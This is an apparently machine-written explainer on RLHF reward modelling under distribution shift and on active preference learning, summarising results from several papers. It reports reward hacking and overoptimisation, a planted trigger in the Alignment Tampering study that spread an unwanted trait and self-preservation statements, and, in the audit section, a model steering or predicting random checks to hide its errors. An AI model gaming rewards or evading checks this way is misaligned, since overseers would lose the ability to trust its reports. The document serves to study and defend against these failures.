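| Two short | The longer | 64% | 4% | 1/16 |
| Two long | The shorter | 4% | 64% | 16 |
| One of each | Either, equally often | 32% | 32% | 1 |

The judge prefers the longer response in 80% of the first policy's pairs, so the reward model learns that longer is better. In the later policy's pairs, the judge prefers the longer response only 20% of the time. More labels from the first policy wouldn't help, because 80% of them would support the same rule.

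*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) makes this argument in general. If no reward model in the class matches the judge exactly, the one that fits best on the first policy's responses is usually not the one that fits best on a later policy's. So even with unlimited labels, the fitted reward model is inconsistent after the first update, and the later updates computed from it are generally inconsistent too. The paper attributes this to the combination of a misspecified model and shifted inputs, which also causes errors when a straight line fitted to one part of a curve is used to predict another part.

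A changing policy does no harm if the reward is also accurate on the new responses. For example, *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, with rewards from a judge model and checked all 25,600 answers from each training run against an answer key. The judge's stated probabilities had a calibration error of 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a more standard way of reading its confidence. The judge's average reward never exceeded the share of correct answers, so the policy didn't find a way to earn undeserved reward.

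### The weight as a ratio of two policies

A reward model can be refitted to the later policy without new labels by weighting each pair by the ratio of its probability under the later policy to its probability under the earlier one. In the summary example, a short summary is a quarter as likely under the later policy and a long one four times as likely. Multiplying the ratios for the two summaries in a pair gives the weights in the last column of the table. Of 1,000 labelled pairs, the 640 with two short summaries count as 40, and the 40 with two long ones count as 640. The weighted data support "shorter is better" 80% of the time, as the later policy's own pairs would.

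For a prompt s with responses a and b, the weight is

w = [π_now(a | s) · π_now(b | s)] / [π_first(a | s) · π_first(b | s)],

where π_now and π_first are the probabilities under the current and first policies. The probability of the prompt and the judge's chance of preferring a to b would appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so they cancel. A developer who has kept both policies can compute this ratio exactly.

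Ackermann and colleagues prove that the weighted reward model is consistent for the current policy if the weights have an upper limit W. With probability at least 1 − δ, its loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most

W · [4ℜ + C · √(2 ln(2/δ)/N)],

where N is the number of labelled pairs, C is the largest possible loss and ℜ measures how flexible the reward model is. For parametric models with bounded parameters, ℜ shrinks to zero as N grows. The whole bound is proportional to W, so a policy that moves far from the first one makes it very loose.

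An exact correction would need a new reward model after every update, which would take too much computation. Ackermann and colleagues instead train in stages. The first stage is ordinary PPO. At the start of each later stage, they do the following:

1. Compute the weight of every labelled pair under the current policy.
2. Train a new reward model on the original labels with these weights.
3. Make the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty, so that the policy stays close to the responses for which the new reward model was weighted.
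4. Reset the optimiser and the network with which PPO predicts future reward, then continue PPO with the new reward model.

They first tried this on a toy problem in which each "response" was a point in a plane. The true reward had many peaks, and the reward model was a network with four hidden units, too small to represent it. Ordinary PPO improved at first and then got worse. With full weights and a new reward model after every 200,000 samples, the policy came close to the best possible policy in three stages.

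### Win rates

The language-model experiments covered summaries of Reddit posts and short chatbot requests. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model, was the judge in place of people. It labelled 278,496 pairs for each first policy and also judged the final responses. The table shows how often it preferred a policy's response to the dataset's reference response. Each stage used 100,000 sampled responses. On the summaries, ordinary PPO used as many as the three-stage method.

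| Task | Model | Seeds | First policy | PPO | Corrected, two stages | Corrected, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Pythia 1B | 3 | 17.8% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 1 | 31.6% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries | Pythia 2.8B | 1 | 28.1% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries | Pythia 6.9B | 1 | 27.5% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot | Pythia 1B | 1 | 12.5% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
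| Chatbot | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 1 | 39.3% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The 6.9B runs used GRPO, a related algorithm, instead of PPO. The gains are large on summaries but only three to four percentage points on the chatbot task, where each result comes from a single random seed. For the 1B model on summaries, the standard deviation between seeds was 2.7 points for PPO and 1.7 points for the three-stage method, so the gap of almost 11 points between them is unlikely to be due to chance. The three-stage method also did better when GPT-4.1 nano, a small commercial language model, replaced the reward model as judge, winning 70.4% of comparisons to PPO's 57.0%. Neither judge was human.

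For the 1B model, the correction increased total training time by only 19%, from 549 to 653 minutes on eight GPUs, mostly because of the two extra reward models.

### How much the weights contribute

In the language model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues raised each weight to the power 0.001 to limit variance. This turns a ratio of e^100 into e^0.1, or about 1.105. In the main experiments, they also replaced the first policy in the denominator with a mixture of 90% first policy and 10% current policy. The mixture keeps the ratio below 10, so no weight can exceed about 1.0023. Weights can fall further from 1 for pairs that have become much less likely, since a ratio of e^−100 becomes about 0.905.

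Weights this close to 1 would not correct the summary example. Ratios of 1/16 and 16 become about 0.997 and 1.003, so the 640 pairs of short summaries still count as about 638 and the 40 pairs of long ones as about 40. The reward model would still learn that longer is better.

An experiment with the 1B model on summaries, using one random seed, shows where most of the improvement came from.

| Method | Win rate |
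|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with only the resets | 60.0% |
| PPO with only the changed KL reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Changing the KL reference while keeping the original reward model gained 7.9 points. The full two-stage method added another 1.1, less than the usual variation between seeds. Three stages scored 4.2 points above the run with only the new reference, but one seed is not enough to tell how much of that gain is due to the weights. None of these runs retrained the reward model with all weights equal. A newly trained reward model has somewhat different errors from the old one, and that alone might help a policy that has begun to exploit the old errors.

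Larger weights didn't clearly help either. In two-stage runs without the mixture, powers of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%, against 64.4% for PPO. A ratio of e^100 becomes about 1.105 at a power of 0.001 and about 20 at a power of 0.03. If the weights caused most of the gain, a change this large should visibly affect the win rate.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the labelled pairs without a separate reward model. Weighted Preference Optimization multiplies each pair's DPO loss by the current policy's probabilities for the two responses, rather than by the importance ratio. Ackermann and colleagues point out that this corrects the shift only if the first policy gave all responses the same probability. In their results, the weighted method did better than DPO in three of the six settings and worse in the other three, although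 they describe it as a consistent improvement.

### Weights on long texts

The weights need such strong flattening because responses are long. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The weight of a whole text is therefore the product of its token ratios, as *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out. If every token in a 50-token summary has become 10% more likely, the summary's ratio is 1.1^50, or about 117. A pair of such summaries gets a weight of almost 14,000.

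A rough calculation shows how quickly this reduces the effective amount of data. Suppose the logarithm of a response's ratio follows a normal distribution under the first policy. If the KL divergence is D, n weighted pairs are equivalent to about n × e^(−4D) equally weighted ones. At a divergence of about 3 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), 278,496 labelled pairs are equivalent to about one. Policies often move much further than that. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compares policies at divergences of 50 to 200 nats and beyond.

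Ackermann and colleagues suggest choosing the power so that the weight is roughly the geometric mean of the token ratios, which doesn't grow with length. For their longest chatbot responses, of 106 tokens, that power would be about 0.009. They used 0.001, which makes the correction even weaker.

Other work disagrees about whether weights on whole texts are usable. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* reports that they can work well when fine-tuning on existing responses. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026), a model learned to give, on its first attempt, the kind of answer it gives after written feedback. Even a moderate difference between the two kinds of answer can produce a few enormous weights. In that paper's experiments, dropping the weights added bias but consistently improved both stability and final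 performance.

### Responses the first policy almost never wrote

The proof of consistency requires that the first policy could have produced every response the current one can. Language models always meet this condition formally, because they give every sequence of tokens some positive probability, but in practice that probability may be far too small to matter.

Suppose one in a million of the first policy's summaries is long. Among 278,496 pairs, the chance that any pair contains two long summaries is less than one in a million. Importance weighting would give such a pair an enormous weight, but the data almost certainly contains none. The reward model then has no evidence about which of two long summaries the judge prefers, and it has to extrapolate from short ones.

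Any particular long text is improbable, even for the policy that wrote it, so the data need to include similar responses rather than identical ones. The ratio still indicates the scale of the problem. At a divergence of 50 nats, the current policy's responses are typically around e^50 times as likely under that policy as under the first one. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) uses the chi-square divergence to measure how well the reward model's training data cover the policy's responses. This divergence equals the average squared weight minus one, so it is large exactly when weighting is imprecise.

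In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, Wu and Choudhury (2025) avoid the ratio by training a reward model on labelled texts from one domain and unlabelled texts from another, making its internal representations of the two hard to tell apart. They measure the difference by how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other, which is meaningful even if the two don't overlap. For preferences carried over from English to Korean, Thai and Chinese, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 66.1%. But for scores carried over from short arguments to long student essays, the correlation with the true scores rose only from 0.52 to 0.58, whereas training on labelled essays gave 0.86. Unlabelled texts provide examples of the new responses but not a judge's ratings of them. The tests also used fixed sets of texts, not responses from a policy in training.

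### Collecting fresh labels

Collecting new judgements of the current policy's responses directly solves the problem of missing responses. These judgements need no importance weights because the sample comes from the policy being trained. Collecting them takes the judge's time, however, and *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that most training still relies on comparisons collected in advance.

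*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compared several schedules for collecting preference labels to train a language model with 9 billion parameters. One collected labels only on responses from the initial policy. Another retrained the reward model and policy after every 25,600 labels, and a third updated both after every 64. A reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the human choices. Both schedules that updated the policy did much better than the first. The best method also chose which two responses to compare, and with fewer than 20,000 labels it matched what the first schedule achieved with 200,000. This tenfold saving therefore comes partly from labeling responses from updated policies and partly from choosing which responses to compare.

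Under continuous updates, the performance of earlier algorithms of this kind collapsed after some number of batches. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every reinforcement signal.

Wolf and colleagues examined whether repeated rounds end overoptimisation. They trained a policy with 410 million parameters for four rounds. In each round, a larger reward model, again standing in for people, labelled pairs for 1,000 prompts. After one round, the true reward fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats. After four rounds, it stayed positive even beyond that distance. Most of the gain came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained whatever choices the researchers made.

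Reward models trained on labels from all rounds did better than those trained on only the latest labels, even though most of the combined labels came from earlier policies. One reason is that the combined set was larger. Another may be that Wolf and colleagues started each round of this comparison from the initial policy, so during training the policy again produced the kinds of responses that the early labels covered. Policies that continued from the previous round's result often failed to recover from earlier overoptimisation.

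### When better answers carry an unwanted trait

Fresh labels and weights both aim to make the labelled responses match the current policy's. They don't help if the policy's good responses differ from its bad ones in a way that doesn't itself affect the judge's preference. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, built such a policy. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B so that, when a prompt contained "can you", it gave either a helpful answer that repeatedly mentioned "AI" or a poor, often harmful answer that didn't. The two kinds were meant to be equally common, and 42.4% of its responses to such prompts mentioned "AI".

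The researchers then ran ordinary preference training. They sampled four responses to each of 5,120 prompts, and GPT-4.1 ranked them by helpfulness and harmlessness. The best and worst responses to each prompt formed a labelled pair. In 41.21% of pairs, only the preferred response mentioned "AI", and in 0.12% only the rejected one did. When twenty people judged responses to 1,000 prompts, the figures were 36.05% and 1.31%.

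When two responses had similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the word "AI" 79.4% of the time, but the reward model trained on its rankings preferred the one with "AI" in 76.9% of similar test pairs. PPO raised the share of the policy's responses that mentioned "AI" from 19.4% to nearly 100%, and DPO had the same effect. GPT-4.1 also judged the responses to be better after training, so the win rate did not reveal this change. Nine other traits also became more common under a simpler method that samples several responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. These traits included sexist claims, promotion of particular brands and statements favouring the model's own preservation.

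Weighting by output probability would not remove the effect. The weights correct for differences between two policies' responses, but here the reward model is misled by a pattern within one policy's responses. When only one response in a pair mentions "AI", the judge chose that response 99.7% of the time. To reverse this, each exception would need to count more than 300 times as much as each of the other pairs. Output probabilities don't justify such weights because they contain no information about why the judge preferred a response.

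As the policy comes to mention "AI" in every response, full weights would shift emphasis to pairs in which both responses mention it. These pairs show which answer is more helpful but contain no evidence for or against the word. At most, the weights could remove the word's effect on the reward model's scores. Good answers without the word would still be almost absent from the data, because weighting cannot add examples.

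New labels had a similar effect in the experiment. Hahm and colleagues added judgements of the best policy's responses over several rounds, restarting from the initial policy each time. In the second and third rounds, the trait spread as fast as before. By the fifth, so many labelled pairs mentioned "AI" in both responses that the trait spread much less, but response quality also improved more slowly.

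Four independently trained reward models all preferred responses without the word "AI" when the content was similar. Selecting the best of several responses with any of them still made the word more common, because the policy's good answers were the ones that contained it. Even when the answers with "AI" were only slightly better, selecting the best of 16 raised their share from 11.0% to 33.2%. The share didn't rise when the two kinds of answers were about equally good.

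The researchers trained in this link between quality and an unwanted trait, so it is unclear whether ordinary training produces one. The resulting labels can still affect other models. A Qwen3-4B model without the link mentioned "AI" in 10.0% of its responses before PPO on the biased labels and in 21.4% at its best checkpoint. Replacing 5% of the pairs in ordinary preference data with biased ones was enough to spread the trait through selection of the best of several responses.

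Someone who knew about the trait could get the missing evidence by having a judge compare responses that differ only in that trait. Finding an unknown trait is harder. Hahm and colleagues looked for prompts whose responses fall into a high-reward cluster and a separate low-reward cluster. Among the prompts their method flagged most often, the most common two-word phrase was "can you", the trigger they had planted, but the method had a false positive rate of 56%.

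## Choosing which outputs a judge sees

Suppose a language model has answered 10,000 questions and flagged 1,000 of its answers as unsure. It got 20% of the flagged answers and 2% of the 9,000 confident ones wrong. That makes 200 errors among the flagged answers and 180 among the confident ones, so the true error rate is 3.8%.

A team with little time for checking might send a judge only the flagged answers. The judge would report an error rate of 20%, more than five times the true rate, and would miss all 180 confident errors. If the team also trained the model on the judge's corrections, those corrections would include none of the confident errors, just as the threshold learner got no labels from group B.

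The team can avoid this by also checking a random 5% of the confident answers. That takes about 450 more checks and finds about 9 errors. Each has an importance weight of 20, so together they represent about 180 errors. The estimated error rate is then (200 + 180)/10,000, or 3.8%. The number of errors found varies by chance, which gives the estimate a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points.

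The team's design is not the best use of 1,450 checks for estimating the overall error rate alone. A plain random sample of that size has a standard error of 0.46 points, and checking about 350 flagged answers and 1,100 confident ones reduces it to 0.40. But the team's design finds about 209 errors to correct, while the plain random sample would find only about 55.

### A coin outside the model's control

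The weight of 20 is correct only if every confident answer, right or wrong, had a one in twenty chance of being checked. The model may decide which answers to flag, and it may even set the query probabilities, as the learner in importance-weighted active learning does. But the random draw has to come from a source that the model can't influence or predict. If the model could steer checks away from its errors, a wrong confident answer might have only a 2.5% chance of being checked when the team had recorded 5%. The judge would then find about 4.5 confident errors, the weights would turn them into 90, and the estimated error rate would be 2.9%. Nothing in the checked answers would reveal the problem. If the model could predict the draw, it could answer differently when it expected a check.

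The team also needs to record each probability when it makes the draw. If it later raises the rate from 5% to 10%, the earlier answers still need a weight of 20 and the later ones a weight of 10. Estimating the probabilities afterwards is a poor substitute. Pan and Pan's estimated weights left most of the selection bias in place because the estimates omitted part of what determined the selection. Extreme weights didn't cause the problem, since in one version the largest weight was 3.83 and the 515 weighted answers were worth about 472 equally weighted ones.

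### Which pairs to compare

Active preference learning applies active learning to comparisons, in which a judge sees two responses to a prompt and picks the better one. The algorithm chooses the prompts, the two responses to each prompt, or both, usually by a score it computes from the current model. The judge's choices then train a reward model or, with DPO, the policy itself.

The selection methods below train on the chosen pairs without importance weights. Most of them always take the highest-scoring pairs, so they have no query probabilities to weight by. Ackermann and colleagues use weights to address a different problem, drift in the policy that generates the responses.

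Whether the lack of weights matters depends on whether the judge's preferences fit the assumed model. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, which predicts the judge's choice from the difference between the two outputs' scores. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that the policy DPO converges to is independent of the choice of pairs only if the judge's preferences follow this model. Otherwise, the choice of pairs affects the result even with unlimited labels. Real preferences often don't fit the model, for example when people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

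*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives a small example of the harm uneven sampling can do. Three responses have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The training data contain 50 comparisons between the first and third responses, but only five of the second with each of the others. After DPO, the policy gives the three responses probabilities of 47%, 21% and 32%. It orders the first and third correctly but ranks the best response last, and its average reward is lower than before training. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO raises the average reward.

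### Near-ties

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, aim to find the right winner in every pair with as few labels as possible. For each pair, their algorithm estimates the difference in reward and a confidence interval around it. If the interval lies entirely above or below zero, the winner is already clear. If it contains zero, the algorithm calculates how much the interval would have to shrink to exclude zero:

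remaining uncertainty = half-width of the interval − |estimated difference|.

The algorithm scores each pair by subtracting the absolute estimated difference from the interval's half-width, then queries the pair with the highest score. A pair with an estimated difference of 2 ± 1.5 scores −0.5, because its winner is clear despite the wide interval. A pair at 0.1 ± 0.4 scores 0.3, so the algorithm queries it first. A rule based only on interval width would choose the 2 ± 1.5 pair.

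Zhao and Jun's rule can need far fewer labels than a method that reduces the uncertainty of all pairs equally. Suppose there are d unrelated pairs, all easy except one, whose reward difference is a small number ε. The equal-uncertainty method needs on the order of d/ε² labels, because it keeps querying the easy pairs until it has settled the hard one. Zhao and Jun's rule needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 200 labels instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

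They also give a more elaborate algorithm, with a proof that it gets every winner right with high probability. Its confidence bound isn't valid for labels that influenced later queries, so the algorithm records the pairs it queries, collects a new label for each one at the end, and fits the final reward model to the new labels alone. This avoids the problem without weights but roughly doubles the number of labels. The proof also assumes that the reward model can represent the judge's preferences exactly.

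Zhao and Jun tested the simpler rule on Anthropic's dataset of human comparisons of helpful and harmless responses. They kept a small language model, Gemma 2, fixed and trained only a linear reward model on its internal representations, adding 50 labels at a time. Over 50 runs, reward models trained with the rule predicted human choices more accurately than those trained with random selection or four other methods. They also picked better responses from sets of eight, according to two larger reward models, although some of the confidence intervals for the improvement included zero. Zhao and Jun did not train a policy with these reward models.

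Plain uncertainty sampling, which queries the pair with the smallest estimated difference, did far worse than every other method in a separate test on artificial data. The test had 40 hard pairs, which all resembled one another, and 60 easy pairs. Uncertainty sampling used most of its queries on the hard pairs and left many of the easy ones unsettled.

### Clear winners

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, selects pairs of responses that probably differ a lot in quality. It collects responses to each prompt from 30 language models with 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. A group of 20 small networks predicts the quality of every response and the uncertainty of that prediction. The method uses these predictions to pick two responses, and a large language model judges them. After every 64 prompts, the networks learn from the new judgements.

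They tested two selection rules. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest quality gap that is still plausible. DRTS draws a plausible set of quality scores at random and takes the response that scores best, then draws another set and takes the one that scores worst. The table compares them with other rules on the same prompts. The second column shows the average gain on four benchmarks when DPO trains an 8-billion-parameter policy on the pairs, and the third shows the gain of a reward model trained on them. The last column gives the judge's average scores, out of 5, for the preferred and rejected responses.

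| Rule for choosing the pair | Policy's gain | Reward model's gain | Preferred and rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 | 4.5 and 3.6 |
| InfoMax: most uncertain comparison | 0.016 | 0.297 | 3.7 and 3.2 |
| DTS: two likely best responses | 0.023 | 0.224 | 4.9 and 4.6 |
| DRTS | 0.127 | 0.312 | 4.8 and 2.0 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.339 | 4.7 and 2.1 |
| DeltaQwen: a large and a small Qwen 3 model | 0.137 | 0.100 | 4.5 and 2.9 |

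Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from the two new rules did better than policies trained on 60,000 random pairs. Rules that search for the best response, such as DTS, did worse than random selection because they mostly compared two good answers, and the policy learned little from those pairs.

The gain for policies persisted when Melikidze and colleagues repeated the selection with five random seeds, averaging 0.114 for DRTS and 0.101 for DeltaUCB. The gain for reward models is less certain. Over the five seeds, DRTS averaged 0.277 and DeltaUCB 0.282, about the same as the result for random pairs, although DRTS also beat random selection by 0.03 to 0.04 on two other collections of prompts. DeltaQwen, which needs no judge because it always assumes that the larger model's response is better, produced the best policy in the table. However, it produced a poor reward model and lost much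 of its advantage when the researchers replaced DPO with two related training methods.

An algorithm can also choose prompts instead of pairs. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) sample several responses to each prompt and use a reward model to predict the outcome of every comparison between them. A question like "Are you an AI assistant?" gets nearly the same answer every time, so all the predictions are close to 50%. A request for help with hacking a computer gets both refusals and instructions, so the predictions vary widely. Guo and colleagues prove that the size of a prompt's DPO update is at most proportional to the cube root of this variance, so training on prompts with little variance can't change the policy much. Training on the 10% of prompts with the highest variance in UltraFeedback, a standard preference dataset, gave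 better results than training on all of them.

### When random selection does as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no such advantage in online DPO, where the policy being trained writes the responses. The active method selected the prompts on which the policy's responses were least predictable. Among the pairs of responses to those prompts, it chose those with the largest difference in the reward implied by the policy's own probabilities. The researchers compared this method with random selection on harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions, using four policies and several judges, with three runs per setting.

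Random selection had the higher average win rate against the starting policy in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and policy, though many of the differences were small. It also did better in all six combinations in which the judge came from OpenAI's GPT-5 family. With GPT-5 as the judge, a 7-billion-parameter policy won 54.7% of comparisons after training on random pairs and 49.0% after active selection, so active selection left it no better than at the start. Each cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds with the active method and 9 seconds with random selection.

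Active selection prevented some collapses, in which a policy loses much of its general ability. On the harmlessness task with Gemma-2B, random selection reduced average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks by 9.6 points with one judge and by 12.4 with another. These averages and their large spread suggest that about one run in three collapsed with random selection. With active selection, accuracy hardly changed. But this protection was unreliable. Across all 27 combinations, average accuracy fell by more than nine points in six with random selection and in three with active selection. On general instructions, Gemma-2B lost more than nine points under both methods with one judge.

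Win rates don't reveal these collapses. In one example, Gemma-2B's responses averaged 206 characters at first, but by step 500 all 16 sampled responses were empty. The reward model used as the judge still scored the policy above its starting version more than 70% of the time.

Oh and colleagues tested only one active method, on models of up to 7 billion parameters, so their results don't rule out gains from other methods or in larger models. The source of the responses may also explain much of the disagreement with Melikidze and colleagues. A single policy's responses to a prompt tend to be similar, so a selection rule has few distinct options. Responses from the 30 models Melikidze and colleagues used vary much more. The gains from DRTS fell substantially with only the 15 largest models, but DRTS did about as well with the five largest and five smallest as with all 30.

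The scores also differed, as Melikidze and colleagues trained separate networks to predict quality and updated them with the judge's verdicts, while Oh and colleagues used the policy's own probabilities. Good uncertainty estimates are hard to get from large neural networks, which *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) describes as a key challenge for active reward learning. No experiment has varied the source of the responses and the score separately, so it is unclear how much each contributes. Near-ties are good queries for finding out which response a judge prefers, but clear winners give DPO less noisy training examples.

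### Errors that no longer cancel

These methods treat the judge's choices as the preferences to learn. If the judge is a language model standing in for people, its choices may differ from theirs, and selection can make the difference matter more. Suppose a judge gives the longer of two responses a 60% chance of being better, both for questions about code and for casual chat. People prefer the longer response 50% of the time for code and 70% for chat. In reference data with equal numbers of both, people prefer the longer response 60% of the time, so the judge looks perfectly calibrated. If an active learner then selects 80% code questions, people would prefer the longer response in only 54% of the selected pairs, but the judge's estimate is still 60%, so a reward model trained on its labels will overrate length.

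Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, express this in a general equation. For a pair z, let δ(z) be the judge's probability of preferring the first response minus the probability that people would prefer it. Let X(z) be the difference between the two responses' features, such as their lengths. The average of δ(z) · X(z) measures how far the judge's errors push the reward model towards or away from a feature. If b_ref is this average in the reference data and b_sel is the average in the selected pairs, then

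b_sel = b_ref + E_ref[(ω(z) − 1) · δ(z) · X(z)],

where ω(z) is the pair's frequency among the selected pairs divided by its frequency in the reference data. In words, the bias after selection is the bias that was already there plus the errors that selection has thrown out of balance. In the example, X is 1, because the first response is always the longer one. The judge's error is +0.1 for code and −0.1 for chat, so b_ref is zero. Selection makes ω 1.6 for code and 0.4 for chat, and b_sel is 0.06, the gap between 60% and 54%.

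Weighting each selected pair by 1/ω restores the reference mix and removes the second term, but it leaves b_ref unchanged. If people had preferred the longer response half the time for both kinds of question, the judge would have been 10 points too high on both, and the weighted data would contain the same error. Even when b_ref is zero, the weights only make the judge's errors on the two kinds of question cancel on average again. The judge is still wrong about code, which matters if people will mainly use the policy for code.

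### Selecting pairs with the judge's errors in mind

Du and colleagues instead model the judge's errors and account for them when choosing pairs. Their method, nuisance-adjusted optimal design (NAOD), first learns what kinds of errors the judge makes from past comparisons labelled by both people and the judge. It then chooses new pairs for the judge before any of them are labelled. Finally, it fits the human reward and the size of the judge's errors together, using the judge's labels and a smaller set of human ones.

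This joint fit changes which pairs are worth judging. If longer responses are also the ones the judge overrates, a vote for the longer response says little about what people want. With one number for the human reward and one for the judge's error, the useful information in a set of pairs is

A − C²/D,

where A is the information about the human reward if the judge's error were known, D is the information about that error, and C measures how hard the two are to tell apart. A set with A = 10, D = 5 and C = 6 provides only 2.8 units of useful information. Another with A = 7, D = 5 and C = 1 provides 6.8, even though it looks less informative at first. NAOD also gives priority to the parts of the reward that would change the policy most if they were wrong.

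The researchers tested NAOD with 17 language-model judges on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers. They used 15 budgets, each with 32 to 512 human labels and 256 to 1,024 judge labels, and repeated everything on 15 random splits of the data. They mainly measured regret, which is how far the policy implied by the fitted reward is from the one implied by a reference model of human preferences.

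| Rule for choosing pairs | Regret, in thousandths | Accuracy in predicting human choices |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 8.86 | 57.8% |
| Most uncertain pairs | 13.42 | 57.1% |
| Random | 4.88 | 58.2% |
| Same method, ignoring the judge's errors when choosing | 2.81 | 58.2% |
| NAOD | 1.99 | 58.3% |

NAOD's regret was 29.1% lower than that of an otherwise identical method that ignored the judge's errors when choosing pairs, and it was lower in 14 of the 15 splits. Choosing the most uncertain pairs gave higher regret than collecting no new labels. But the improvement in predicting actual human choices was tiny. Regret depends on the reference model, which the researchers fitted to other human labels from the same source.

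NAOD also needs a good description of the judge's errors. In a simulation, it did worse than the method that ignored the errors when there were few past comparisons, equally well when there were about as many past comparisons as new judge labels, and better when there were twice as many. In the Chatbot Arena test, NAOD had 8,575 past comparisons, which did not count towards the labelling budgets.

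### Weights and wrong verdicts

The same limit applies to the audit of 10,000 answers. Suppose the draw is fair but the judge misses half of the confident errors it is shown. It reports about 4.5 of them, and the estimated error rate is 2.9%, the same as when the model steered checks away from its errors. The true query probabilities would have corrected the estimate when the model steered the checks, but they can't correct it here because the recorded probabilities are already right and the mistakes are in the verdicts.

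The weights also magnify false alarms. If the judge finds every error but also marks 1% of correct answers as wrong, it produces about four false alarms among the confident answers it checks, each of which counts for 20, and about eight among the flagged answers. Together, these raise the estimated error rate from 3.8% to about 4.8%.

To correct such mistakes, the team needs more reliable verdicts on some of the same answers. It can have a person recheck a random sample of them, again recording each answer's probability of being selected. The sample has to include answers the judge passed as correct, because rechecking only the errors it reported would reveal false alarms but not the errors it missed.
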